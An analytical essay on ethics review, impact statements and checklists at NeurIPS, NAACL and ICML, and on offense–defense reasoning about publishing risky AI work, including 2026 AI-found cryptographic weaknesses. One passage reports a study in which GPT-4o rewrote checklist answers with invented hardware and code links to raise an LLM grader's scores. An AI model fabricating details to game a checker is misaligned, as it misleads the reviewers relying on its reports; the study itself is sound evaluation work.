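In 2022, NeurIPS tried to make ethics review more consistent by updating the guidelines and adding a list of withdrawn datasets, so that authors and reviewers could check datasets themselves. The ethics chairs invited 328 people to serve as ethics reviewers, and 128 agreed, according to *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022).

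Reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main track but gave no category for 115 of them. The organisers had to check these by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103, about a quarter of all main-track flags. The true number of mistaken flags was probably higher, because some of the other 304 may also have been wrong. The organisers again used keyword searches to find problems that reviewers had missed.

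Reviewers flagged 81 papers in the Datasets and Benchmarks track, about 18% of its submissions, compared with 4% in the main track. The higher rate is unsurprising, since a paper that introduces a dataset raises immediate questions about consent, privacy and copying material from websites, while a paper on a faster training method may raise none of these.

Ethics reviewers confirmed problems in 31 of the 81 dataset papers. They considered the problems minor in two papers and serious in 25. In the remaining four, the problems were severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, with a written justification, but the track chairs made the final decision.

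Some participants were still unsure what the process was for. On OpenReview, the reviewing site NeurIPS used, someone asked whether ethical problems alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper. NeurIPS had said in its 2020 call for papers that they could, and had rejected papers on those grounds. Luccioni and colleagues still treated the question as open and planned to discuss it at the conference.

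### NAACL's stricter check on flags

The North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL), which runs a leading conference on language processing, had already found a way to deal with unexplained flags. Its 2021 ethics committee had 38 reviewers from 22 countries, and none of them reviewed a paper by authors working in the same country. According to NAACL (2021), this reduced the risk of repercussions for committee members.

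Ordinary reviewers flagged 156 papers across three tracks, including 8% of main-track papers, nearly three times the rate at NeurIPS the same year. The ethics chairs then asked reviewers who had given no reason to supply one or withdraw the flag. These requests and a quick check by the chairs cut the number to 113, and two ethics reviewers assessed each remaining paper.

By then, 30 of the papers still had a realistic chance of acceptance. The ethics chairs recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 with conditions and rejecting four. The programme chairs made the final decisions and conditionally accepted only seven papers, six of which eventually got in.

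NAACL's programme chairs thought ethics review was valuable but very hard for a conference to do well. In *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), they argued that institutional review boards should examine a study while researchers are designing it. Such a board may spend months discussing changes, which is impossible during a conference's review period. The chairs also felt unqualified to judge whether a team had broken a website's terms of service, and wanted to leave that to universities' and companies' lawyers.

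This is a good argument for consent and data collection, where a late objection often can't repair the damage, but a weaker one for downstream consequences, which these boards are poorly suited to judge. The programme chairs acknowledged that boards would need to learn about AI's effects on society and that some authors have no board or legal department. They suggested that the association set up a board for those authors. In 2022, NeurIPS decided not to require approval from such boards because access to them varies so much between countries.

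The ethics chairs were more optimistic. They saw the process mainly as a way to teach the field and hoped that considering social impact would eventually become a normal part of every review. Language-processing conferences have kept the requirement to explain flags. ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service for these conferences, warns in its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that too many flags burden reviewers and can hold back valuable research.

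### The code of ethics and conflicting counts

NeurIPS published a draft code of ethics in 2022 and adopted a code in April 2023. It also began requiring main-track reviewers to name at least one specific concern when they flagged a paper. That year 396 people signed up as ethics reviewers, about three times as many as in 2022.

NeurIPS (2023) reported that the share of papers flagged had fallen, and took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. But its 2022 figures differ from those Luccioni and colleagues had published, and it did not explain why.

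| Papers flagged | 2022, as first reported | 2022, as reported in 2023 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main track | 419 | 362 | 395 |
| Datasets and Benchmarks | 81 | 112 | 107 |
| Total | 500 | 474 | 502 |

Whether the number of flagged papers rose or fell depends on which figures are used. NeurIPS was pleased that reviewers had flagged fewer dataset papers than the year before, but by the original count they had flagged 26 more. The number of flags in the main track either rose by 33 or fell by 24. The overall rate fell on either count, from 4.6% or 4.4% of submissions to 3.8%.

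The fall in flags has several possible explanations, including better behaviour by authors. In the main track, the new requirement to name a concern probably discouraged careless flags. The requirement can't explain the drop in the datasets track, from 18% or 25% of submissions to 11%. Submissions to that track more than doubled, so the mix of papers may have changed.

Flags for discrimination, bias and fairness in the main track rose from 47 in 2022 to 122 in 2023. NeurIPS described this as nearly triple the previous rate, but it seems to have divided the 2023 figure by the 2022 total of flagged papers. The correct shares are 13% of flagged papers in 2022 and 31% in 2023. Some of the increase may reflect the new form, since in 2022 reviewers named no area for 80 papers and answered "I don't know" for 38.

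### Ethics review in 2026

The code now covers harm to people during research, harm to society afterwards, and ways to reduce both. Most of its provisions on harm to society only require authors to consider or disclose a risk. For example, researchers should say whether others could use their method to commit fraud or impersonate public figures. A few provisions are stricter. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and prohibits circulating work that facilitates illegal activity.

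The code also covers publication. Researchers should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. Anyone who exposes a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. NeurIPS can investigate violations even after the conference, and may revoke a paper's publication or inform the authors' employers. These powers go well beyond those NeurIPS described in 2020.

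According to its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) has ethics reviewers advise the main programme committee, which alone decides which papers to accept. Ethics reviewers assess up to five papers each, mostly within two weeks in July, and suggest ways to reduce harm. NeurIPS says the process is not a punishment, although the committee may in rare cases reject a paper that grossly violates the code. In past cases, it gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. This partly separates the judgement of danger from ordinary review, as the Partnership on AI had proposed.

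Ethics review has become a much bigger job as NeurIPS has grown. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reported 21,575 submissions to the main track, more than twice as many as in 2020, but gave no figures for ethics review. If reviewers had flagged papers at the 2023 rate of 3.2%, about 690 would have needed ethics review. With two reviews per paper and a limit of five papers per person, that would have taken at least 276 ethics reviewers.

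NeurIPS doesn't publicly label papers that reviewers have flagged. If a paper is accepted, its authors may publish its ethics reviews. Rejected papers stay private unless their authors choose otherwise. This protects people from public shaming over a mistaken flag, but it also means Fortnow would still have trouble finding out why NeurIPS had rejected a paper on ethical grounds.

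## The 2021 checklist and the rules that followed

The programme chairs of NeurIPS 2021 replaced the compulsory broader impact statement with a checklist of questions about responsible research. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explained that feedback on the 2020 rule had convinced the chairs that authors wanted more guidance on doing research responsibly and more freedom in how to discuss it. It praised the statement as a big step forward but gave no figures from the 2020 survey of authors, so it's unclear how many had disliked the statement.

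The chairs also wanted to cover more than social consequences, so they combined that topic with reproducibility, for which NeurIPS had used a separate checklist since 2019.

### What authors had to answer

Authors had to complete the checklist when they submitted a full paper. Most questions were about disclosure, such as "Did you describe the limitations of your work?" Authors answered yes, no or not applicable, and could add a short justification and point to the relevant part of the paper. The chairs generally preferred a yes, but told authors that a no was sometimes acceptable and not grounds for rejection. They put the questions in the paper template, hoping that authors would notice them early.

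The chairs asked about negative social consequences but not positive ones. Their examples included disinformation, surveillance and the environmental impact of training huge models. Authors could discuss these anywhere in the paper.

Only two of the 15 questions on the 2024 NeurIPS checklist are wholly about downstream consequences. One is about the work's impacts on society, and the other is about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. A third, on compliance with the code of ethics, covers both consequences and the conduct of the research. The other 12 concern matters such as proofs, error bars, licences and pay for crowdworkers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reprints all 15.

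### How the incentives changed

| | 2020 | 2021 | Effect on authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Write a statement | Answer a question, with "no" allowed | Less reason to pad, but also an easy way to avoid the subject |
| Space | Outside the 8-page limit | Inside a 9-page limit | Discussing harm now takes space from results |
| Content | Benefits and harms | Harms | Less excuse to advertise the work |
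| Candour | No promise of credit | Reviewers told to reward it | Honesty is less risky, if reviewers follow the instruction |

The chairs extended the page limit and encouraged authors to use the extra space for societal impacts, but authors could use it for anything. Suppose a team had nine pages of results. In 2020 it could print eight of them, plus an impact statement of any length. In 2021 it could print all nine, but half a page on impact would leave room for only eight and a half. The team had more space than before, but discussing harm now left less room for results. OpenAI's very long statement on GPT-3 would have displaced much of the paper.

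The instruction to reward candour addressed a weakness of the 2020 rule. But a candid author could still attract an ethics review, and authors could not know whether their reviewers would follow the instruction.

Fewer papers therefore probably discussed impact in 2021. The discussions might have been better on average because researchers with nothing to say could leave them out, although this also allowed researchers to avoid disclosing problems they wanted to hide.

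### A third of papers still discussed impact

In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues tested the first of these expectations. They wrote a program that searched the 2,334 accepted papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact" and extracted the text that followed. It found a discussion in 768 papers, or 32.9%. The year before, about nine in ten accepted papers had at least attempted a statement.

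The true share in 2021 may have been higher, because authors can discuss harm without using any of the phrases. The team read 12 of the 1,566 papers that the program had not flagged and found no discussion of impact, but 12 is a small sample. Even if 22% of the unflagged papers had discussed impact, the team would have had about a 5% chance of finding none in 12. A rate of 22% would mean that nearly half of all accepted papers discussed impact, which is still a far smaller share than in 2020.

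Papers that still discussed impact in the main text did so in a median of 113 words, somewhat fewer than in 2020. Making the discussion voluntary seems to have removed a lot of text without encouraging the remaining authors to go deeper, though length is a poor measure of quality.

### Whom authors held responsible for harm

Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 of the 768 discussions and classified their content. One discussion could fall into several categories.

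| Feature of the discussion | Share of 231 |
|---|---|
| Described benefits, although NeurIPS had asked about harms | 36% |
| Warned against using the work in the wrong setting or for the wrong purpose | 18% |
| Warned about malicious users | 14% |
| Proposed a way to reduce harm | 11% |
| Claimed that theoretical work has no societal impact | 8% |
| Reported having already done something to reduce harm | 2% |

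Authors often assigned responsibility for harm to someone else. Some told practitioners to apply the method carefully, usually without explaining how, and others left the problem to future research. Still others attributed the harm to their whole subfield. For example, Braverman and colleagues, who worked on sorting incomplete data into groups, acknowledged that such methods can raise fairness and privacy problems, but added that their research was "not expected to introduce new negative societal impact beyond what is already known".

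Liu and colleagues worried that writing such statements might strengthen researchers' belief that harm is beyond their control. This worry seems too harsh on some authors. A team that slightly improves a general method can't supervise every hospital that uses it, and the Partnership on AI had advised authors of small advances to refer to existing discussions of shared risks. The criticism is fairer when authors name a serious danger, such as biochemical weapons, but don't say what to do about it.

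A few authors were more specific. One team listed settings that partly reduce the risk of an attack on private data, and said the problem mattered because they hoped to use their method with hospitals. Another said their faster algorithm would reduce the environmental impact of training, although researchers have other reasons to want a faster algorithm.

The researchers suggested that authors think more about well-intentioned users. Authors who consider only malicious users may recommend the wrong remedy. Withholding code may prevent misuse by criminals, but a doctor who trusts a model too much needs to know more about its limits.

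### How authors answered ethics reviewers

The same team read all 96 ethics reviews that were public, covering 50 papers, most of them accepted.

Ethics reviewers mostly asked for more text, recommending additions in 67% of reviews and removals in only 6%. In one exception, a reviewer suggested dropping experiments that predicted whether people were attractive. Reviewers asked authors to identify or discuss a problem about twice as often (51%) as they asked them to reduce it (27%).

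Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews, and in every reply they were open to at least some of the suggestions. One team agreed to replace the withdrawn Tiny Images dataset and said it had used the dataset only because an earlier paper had. Some authors also defended their work. They pointed to benefits in 27% of the replies, said the work was meant only for limited uses in 21%, and corrected the reviewer in 20%.

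This unanimous openness is less impressive because the public sample overrepresents authors who took part in the discussion. Across the whole conference, authors answered only 31% of ethics reviews, which implies a rate of roughly 24% for the reviews that stayed private. Authors also had good reason to be agreeable, because decisions on their papers were still pending. Liu and colleagues did not check whether the authors kept their promises, and Nishi and colleagues found that authors at ICLR often dropped such concessions after a rejection.

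### The checklist spreads to language processing

The 2022 chairs of NAACL, a natural language processing (NLP) conference, adopted a similar checklist. In *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*, they said they had based it largely on the NeurIPS checklist, along with two existing checklists on data and reproducibility. Authors had to fill it in for their paper to appear at the conference. Earlier chairs had found that reviewers flagged ethical problems inconsistently and too late, and the new chairs hoped the checklist would educate authors and reviewers. They built it into ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service, so it spread to other conferences.

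One of those conferences, EMNLP, published the completed checklists of all its accepted papers in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed all 3,214 of them, from the main conference and a second track, Findings, in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* Authors had to say whether their paper discussed potential risks. In the main conference, 53% did not answer yes. Authors answered yes much more often to questions about experiments.

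Many authors seem to have filled in the form carelessly. They were supposed to explain each "no" answer to a question that applied to them, but 45% of these explanations were missing or had ten words or fewer. In 15.5% of main-conference checklists, authors contradicted themselves, for example by saying that they had created no data or software and then that they had documented it.

Jinnath and Zhao acknowledged that word counts can't distinguish lazy explanations from concise ones. Some authors who answered no to the question about risks may also have had none worth discussing. Contradictory answers are better evidence of carelessness, because they can't both be right. The form could easily prevent them by disabling questions that no longer apply.

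A "yes" on the checklist can also be misleading. Some authors who said they had discussed risks cited a section that covered only technical limitations. A reviewer would have to read the section to notice this, and few have time to do that for 23 questions.

Authors have a reason to answer yes. Magnusson and colleagues, cited by Jinnath and Zhao, studied 10,405 submissions and found that papers with more yes answers on an earlier reproducibility checklist were accepted more often. Careful researchers probably write better papers and also have more to report, so the answers themselves may not have helped. But an author who sees the pattern may decide that yes is the safe answer. Magnusson and colleagues also found that some people had given the same answer to every question.

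### What conferences ask for in 2026

NeurIPS has kept the checklist and made it stricter. According to the template reproduced in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), the conference rejects papers without a checklist before review. Authors must now justify every answer in one or two sentences, which was optional in 2021, and the final checklist appears with the published paper. Answering "no" or "not applicable" is still generally not grounds for rejection.

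The question about societal impact has also changed. In 2023, NeurIPS was still asking only about negative impacts, according to the list in *ReviewerGPT?* (2023). By 2024 it was asking about both positive and negative ones, as it had in 2020. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) has the same wording in its checklist and justifies its answer in 23 words, saying that its analysis had no obvious or direct links to potential harms. NeurIPS tells authors to point out harms if there is "a direct path" to them, so such a short answer can be legitimate.

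In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS says that authors don't need a "broader impacts" section but should still consider negative impacts. Any discussion of them must fit within the nine-page limit, and reviewers should reward authors for being open about harm. In the evaluations and datasets track, however, authors may discuss broader impact in an appendix.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has stayed closer to the 2020 rule. In its 2026 call for papers, ICML requires a statement on ethical aspects and future consequences for society, which does not count toward the page limit. ICML still refers authors to a post written for NeurIPS 2020 for tips on writing the statement. Position papers, which argue for a point of view, are exempt because they should explain their impact anyway.

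ICML also provides a two-sentence statement that authors may copy word for word when the consequences of their work are well established for the field. It says that the work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". In practice this is an official opt-out, and it covers more papers than the one NeurIPS offered theorists in 2020, because applied papers can also have well-known consequences.

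The ready-made text saves authors from inventing filler and readers from interpreting it, but it also lets authors meet the requirement without thinking about their work. ICML's only deterrent is a warning that ethics reviewers will see the statement if someone flags the paper. *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a preprint about AI agents that create their own tools, contains ICML's instructions in place of a statement. This was presumably an oversight, and one preprint is little evidence of how most authors behave.

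Nobody seems to have published a count of how many ICML papers use the ready-made text. Counting them would be easy, since the wording is fixed and the papers are public.

| Conference | What authors must provide | Where they discuss impact | Quickest permitted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, main track | Checklist | Anywhere within the page limit | "No" or "not applicable", with a short reason |
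| ICML, main track | Impact statement | Separate section outside the page limit | Two ready-made sentences |
| Conferences using ACL Rolling Review | Responsible NLP checklist | In the paper, with a pointer from the checklist | "Not applicable", with no reason |

These conferences expect more than compliance with formal requirements. Under ICML's *Research Ethics*, adapted from the NeurIPS code, authors should make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their work and discuss them thoughtfully. An author who pastes in the two sentences despite an obvious risk would therefore satisfy the call for papers but not the ethics rules. In 2024, the organisers of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, encouraged researchers to write an "adverse impact statement", according to *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating,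 and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024). They argued that people who study the ethics of computing should consider the harm their own work might do.

### A language model that checked the checklist

In 2024, NeurIPS let authors try an assistant based on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Volunteers could upload a paper with its completed checklist before submitting to the conference. The model received the paper with one checklist question at a time and assessed whether the author's answer was accurate and thorough. It then suggested improvements and marked each answer as fine or needing work, in feedback that reviewers did not see.

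Authors made 234 submissions to the assistant, and 63 people responded to a follow-up survey by Goldberg and colleagues. About 70% found the assistant useful and 70% planned to change something, although they had expected more from it. The most common complaints were that it was inaccurate or too strict. It told every team to improve at least eight of their 15 answers.

The assistant was least reliable on the question about the code of ethics. The researchers ran it several times on the same papers to see whether its scores were stable. On every other question, the scores varied significantly less between runs on one paper than between different papers. On the ethics question, they varied about as much, so an author could not learn much from a single score.

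Most of the changes authors described were small. Of the 35 people who gave details, 14 planned to write better justifications in the checklist, and six planned to add information about experiments, data or computing power. Some teams used the assistant twice, which gave the researchers 40 pairs of checklists to compare. Authors had rewritten at least one justification in 39 pairs, and more than half of the rewritten justifications had at least doubled in length. Three teams changed their answer on societal impact from "not applicable" to "yes". The researchers compared only the checklists, so these teams may have added a discussion to the paper or noticed one that was already there.

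The researchers also tested whether authors could get higher scores from the assistant without improving their papers. They had another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications for all 234 submissions and left the papers unchanged. GPT-4o had three attempts and could use the assistant's feedback each time. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications included made-up details, such as hardware the authors had never mentioned and a web address for their code. The assistant gave these answers full marks even though it had the paper to check them against.

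This is a clear case of gaming, because the checklist improved but the paper didn't change. It shows that a conference should not have used this assistant to police authors. Language models have improved a lot since 2024, so a current one might catch the invented hardware, but authors would have better models too.

### Whether checklists changed papers

The evidence suggests that checklists have mostly documented what authors did, at least on consequences for society. When NeurIPS made discussing those consequences optional, most authors stopped doing it. Checklists may have done more for reproducibility, because a researcher who forgot to report the computing power used can quickly add it. But teams usually fill in the form too late to choose a less dangerous project. One researcher interviewed by Nishi and colleagues described peer review as "really about an editorial process". Nishi and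 colleagues recommend that conferences require a short ethics submission before the full paper, while authors can still change their plans.

Moving the discussion into a checklist may also have made it less visible. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* criticises NeurIPS for putting broader impact into a "long and tedious checklist" that doesn't reach readers, and warns that this teaches researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy. It suggests requiring ethics statements with the abstract, a week before the paper is due. Researchers would then write them before the final rush, but a week is too short to redesign most projects.

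Liu and colleagues covered only 2021, and nobody seems to have repeated their count for later NeurIPS conferences, so the effect of compulsory justifications is unknown. Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers reward candour either, although the checklist's design depends on their doing so.

Some of this would be fairly easy to find out. ICML said it would publish both the original submission and the final version of every paper accepted in 2026, so researchers can check whether authors expanded their impact statements after review. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process. It could ask a random half of authors about harms when they register their abstracts, and the rest only when they submit their papers. Readers who don't know which group each paper came from could then compare the results.

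## What the reforms owed to offense–defense arguments

An offense–defense argument must weigh what defenders would gain from a paper as well as how criminals might misuse it. OpenAI tried to weigh both for GPT-2. NeurIPS and the Partnership on AI shared colleagues and some ideas with the people who developed the argument, but their reforms came mostly from other concerns.

### Shared authors and missing citations

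Shevlane and Dafoe, who wrote the offense–defense framework, also wrote the Centre for the Governance of AI's 2020 guide to impact statements with five others. Dafoe then helped write Prunkl and colleagues' analysis of the NeurIPS requirement, and Shevlane gave feedback on it. Rosie Campbell, who led the Partnership's white paper, had commented on Shevlane and Dafoe's paper, as had Carina Prunkl and OpenAI's Miles Brundage and Jack Clark.

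Some of these connections went back at least to the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which Dafoe, Brundage and Clark had all worked on. Peter Eckersley co-wrote both that report and the Partnership's 2019 article on when to publish high-stakes research. People at OpenAI and the Partnership were therefore concerned about attackers before Shevlane and Dafoe presented their paper in February 2020.

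The dates limit what that paper could have caused. Its main example was the dispute over GPT-2, which OpenAI had finished releasing three months before the paper was presented. NeurIPS announced the impact statement in the same month as the presentation. The organisers may have known of the paper, but Hecht and colleagues had proposed something very similar in 2018, and NeurIPS referred authors to their proposal.

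Later documents show little direct influence either. The paper by Prunkl and colleagues did not cite the offense–defense paper, although Dafoe co-wrote both. It compared the impact statement with institutional review boards and funders' impact rules, and its list of the statement's benefits closely followed a British research funder's framework for responsible innovation (anticipate, reflect, engage and act). Since Dafoe knew the offense–defense argument, its absence suggests that the team saw the statement mainly as a way to make researchers think, and only secondarily as help in deciding what to release.

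None of the 74 notes in the Partnership on AI white paper cites the offense–defense paper. The white paper's acknowledgements list Shevlane among 20 people whose feedback helped shape its ideas. The evidence for Aviv Ovadya's influence is stronger. The Partnership listed him among nine people who had made significant contributions and cited both of his 2019 papers with Jess Whittlestone, including one as a source on ways to publish risky work safely.

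The missing citations make it hard to credit the framework with any particular recommendation. It may still have had an effect, because people can absorb an argument in conversation and never cite it.

### Ideas about attackers, and harms without any

The NeurIPS chairs justified the impact statement partly by the need to consider "potential nefarious uses". The phrase is about attackers, but the chairs did not ask authors whether attackers already had the method or whether the paper would help defenders. They mentioned "the consequences of failure" in the same sentence, and a failure need not involve an attacker.

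The Partnership on AI borrowed more. It looked to biosecurity for precedents, used Bostrom's concept of an information hazard, and suggested removing dangerous details from some papers. It also gave three pieces of advice that correspond to parts of the offense–defense framework:

- Authors should report their computing power, which indicates what an attacker would need.
- Authors of risky work, such as a method for manipulating video, should point to remedies where appropriate, such as programs that detect altered images.
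- People who demonstrate an attack need a way to warn others without handing malicious users an easy means of carrying it out.

The Partnership did not discuss one risk of the first piece of advice, which is that an attacker can also use the figure to plan a budget. This risk is probably small compared with that of releasing the weights, which would let the attacker skip training altogether.

Even the Partnership's preference for wide publication rested partly on a claim about defenders. It argued that publishing most research widely lets people uncover, study and reduce possible harms, as well as enjoy the benefits. A full offense–defense argument would also estimate what attackers learn from the same papers, which the Partnership did not attempt for research in general.

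Shevlane and Dafoe were less confident that openness protects people. But their framework leaves out the general value of science, so someone could accept every step and still publish nearly everything.

The Partnership on AI mostly illustrated the need for early review with accidents and carelessness. In 2016, Microsoft had to suspend its chatbot Tay within 24 hours because it had picked up abusive language from users. Tay is a partial exception because its users were partly to blame. In 2020, a medical chatbot reportedly encouraged a simulated patient to commit suicide, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew an image dataset that contained slurs. The Partnership's examples of harmful research likewise involved surveillance, bias and broken promises about privacy.

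Asking whether an attacker already has a dataset full of slurs makes little sense, because its makers need to repair or withdraw it either way. Research ethics was a better guide for the reformers on harms like these.

### Which reforms asked the necessary questions

The table shows whether the people running each reform recorded the main facts needed for an offense–defense judgement, or required authors to supply them. This is a more demanding test than whether a document mentions attackers, which it can do without affecting any decision. "Partly" means that they asked for something closely related.

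| Reform | Would attackers have the knowledge anyway? | Could attackers use it? | Are there good defences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 staged release | Yes. OpenAI considered how soon others could replicate each size. | Yes. It grouped attackers by skill and monitored their forums. | Yes. It tested detectors and released one. |
| Partnership on AI's recommendations | No, although authors should say how big an advance they have made. | Partly. Authors should report computing power. | Partly. Authors of risky work should point to remedies. |
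| NeurIPS impact statement | No | No | No |
| NeurIPS ethics review | No | No | Partly. Reviewers objected if authors had attacked a public system without properly warning its owner. |
| NeurIPS checklist | No | Only indirectly. Authors report computing power so that others can reproduce the work. | Partly. By 2024, one question was about safeguards for high-risk releases. |

Only OpenAI covered all three columns. It was assessing one family of models over nine months, with its own staff and help from four outside research institutions. A NeurIPS author, by contrast, has a deadline and usually doesn't know what fraudsters can already do. Reviewers would have the same difficulty, and each has several papers to assess.

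The ethics review form had no category for the balance between attackers and defenders. Of the problems that Bengio and colleagues described in 2021, two came closest to it, security flaws that authors had not properly disclosed and systems that could generate disinformation. Reviewers handled the security flaws much as computer security researchers would. For the disinformation systems, they wanted authors to reflect on the danger, which is easier than working out whether publication would increase it.

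OpenAI's statement on GPT-3, with its analysis of potential attackers, shows that the 2020 format left room for more.

OpenAI published a detector with the full GPT-2 model, which gave the release what Shevlane and Dafoe called a "defensive bias". Their paper also describes a risk of this tactic. When the Grover team used its detector to filter Grover's articles, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. A propagandist could use a published detector to filter articles in the same way.

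### How often authors wrote "malicious"

The impact statements give a rough idea of which dangers NeurIPS authors had in mind. Ashurst and colleagues counted the most frequent words in all 1,898 of them.

| Word | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| privacy | 403 |
| biases | 334 |
| bias | 307 |
| fairness | 243 |
| malicious | 113 |
| surveillance | 79 |

"Privacy" appeared 3.6 times as often as "malicious", and the three words about bias and fairness together appeared nearly eight times as often. "Malicious" appeared in at most 6% of the statements.

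This is weak evidence that authors cared less about attackers. They could have written "misuse", "fraud" or "terrorists" instead of "malicious", and some who wrote "malicious" may have been denying that anyone could use their work that way. A passage can also describe deliberate misuse without using the word. A passage on privacy may concern a thief who extracts personal data from a model, and one on face recognition may concern a government that tracks dissidents. "Adversarial" appeared 296 times, but it can refer to attacks on a model or to a training method that involves no attacker.

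There is also an error somewhere in the published list, because "robots" appears twice with different counts.

Evidence from people who read the discussions is better, and it supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues found a warning about malicious users in only 14% of their sample from 2021. But even a perfect count of such warnings would not measure offense–defense reasoning, because an author can warn that criminals might clone voices without considering whether the paper helps criminals more than it helps banks.

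### A small advance or a whole line of research

The Partnership on AI advised that a paper should discuss risks in proportion to its own contribution. This appears to conflict with Shevlane and Dafoe's view that researchers should choose a policy for the whole field.

Suppose 20 teams work on voice cloning one after another, and each reduces the length of recording needed by a fifth. If the first team starts from ten minutes, a fraudster will need only about seven seconds after the last team finishes. None of the 20 papers is a major advance, so under the Partnership's rule each team can write a sentence or two and cite an earlier discussion of voice fraud. A single team that achieved the whole reduction would have to discuss voice fraud at length.

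The rules conflict less than they seem to, because the Partnership's covers how much an author should write, while Shevlane and Dafoe's covers whether and how to publish. The separate risk group that the Partnership proposed could apply the field-wide rule while authors continued to write short statements.

This depends on the group seeing the right papers. If reviewers flag one paper at a time, they may judge each of the 20 reductions harmless. The teams may also keep citing a discussion of voice fraud written when cloning required ten minutes of speech. A conference could address both problems by asking its risk group to review an active line of research every year or two and publish an updated discussion for authors to cite. This would take much less work than 20 separate essays, and it would make the group responsible for noticing the total change.

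The group would still have to decide what counts as one line of research. Shevlane and Dafoe thought "AI" was far too broad, since the offense–defense balance may differ between a lie detector, a robotic soldier and a program that pretends to be human on a dating app. People may also disagree about which kind of system a paper will lead to, especially when a general technique could contribute to all three.

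When OpenAI released GPT-2, it mostly considered the marginal effect of its own decision, taking into account that other laboratories were likely to replicate the model. This was the reform closest to Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, but it departed from one of the framework's main rules, which is to avoid reasoning at the margin. NeurIPS was better placed to follow that rule, but it used its power mainly to decide what authors had to write.

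### The cryptography findings of 2026

Companies now apply offense–defense arguments to discoveries made by their AI models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that researchers had found with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

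Publication was easy to justify in these cases because attackers got nothing they could use immediately, and cryptographers learned about HAWK's weakness before the public depended on it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses. Organisations are moving from older encryption to post-quantum methods, which should withstand quantum computers, and it is much easier to reject a bad method before adopting it.

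The next case was harder. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

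Their statement addresses all three questions in the table above:

- *Would attackers have the knowledge anyway?* The companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The fact that two companies found weaknesses separately supports this, although they did not say whether the weaknesses were the same.
- *Could attackers use it?* They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but withheld the methods.
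- *Are there good defences?* Yes. The US government's post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics. The difficulty is the time it takes to adopt them. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, and brought the date forward to the first half of 2027.

A bank can adopt the new standards without knowing how the old cryptography fails, so publishing the attack would help most defenders very little, while a skilled attacker might need those details. The announcement itself carries some risk, because other capable groups learn from it that there is something to find. But the companies would struggle to persuade people to hurry without giving a reason.

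While the methods are withheld, outside cryptographers can't check how serious the weaknesses are or test for themselves whether the new standards avoid them. They could wait years for the details, rather than the month or two that is usual for a software flaw, because some organisations will be slow to replace their encryption.

### Whether to slow the research itself

Withholding a result is different from not looking for it. According to Digg's summary of a *New York Times* report (2026), the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement.

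The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, because nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few companies. She also argued that cryptography is strong because people have spent decades openly trying to break it. She accepted that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when defenders need time to respond. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting encryption, but no obvious reason to prefer faster research.

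Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument with approval. The argument depends on how soon adversaries would succeed without help, but neither she nor the companies estimated this. For example, suppose an adversary will find a certain weakness in four years, and defenders need three years to replace the affected systems once they know about it. If a company finds the weakness today, defenders finish a year before the adversary finds it. If the company pauses for two years first, they finish a year after.

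The danger in continuing is that someone might steal the discovery. If a spy takes it after one year, the systems are exposed for two years while defenders finish replacing them. With these numbers, and assuming nothing leaks after a pause, continuing causes less exposure on average if the chance of theft is below 50%. If the adversary needed ten years, the pause would cause no exposure, and continuing would only add the risk of theft. Goldwasser's conclusion is therefore most convincing if adversaries are close behind and the companies can protect what they find. The companies' decision to tighten security around their most capable models matters as much to her case as the claim that mathematics cannot be contained.

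### Redactions to avoid helping rivals

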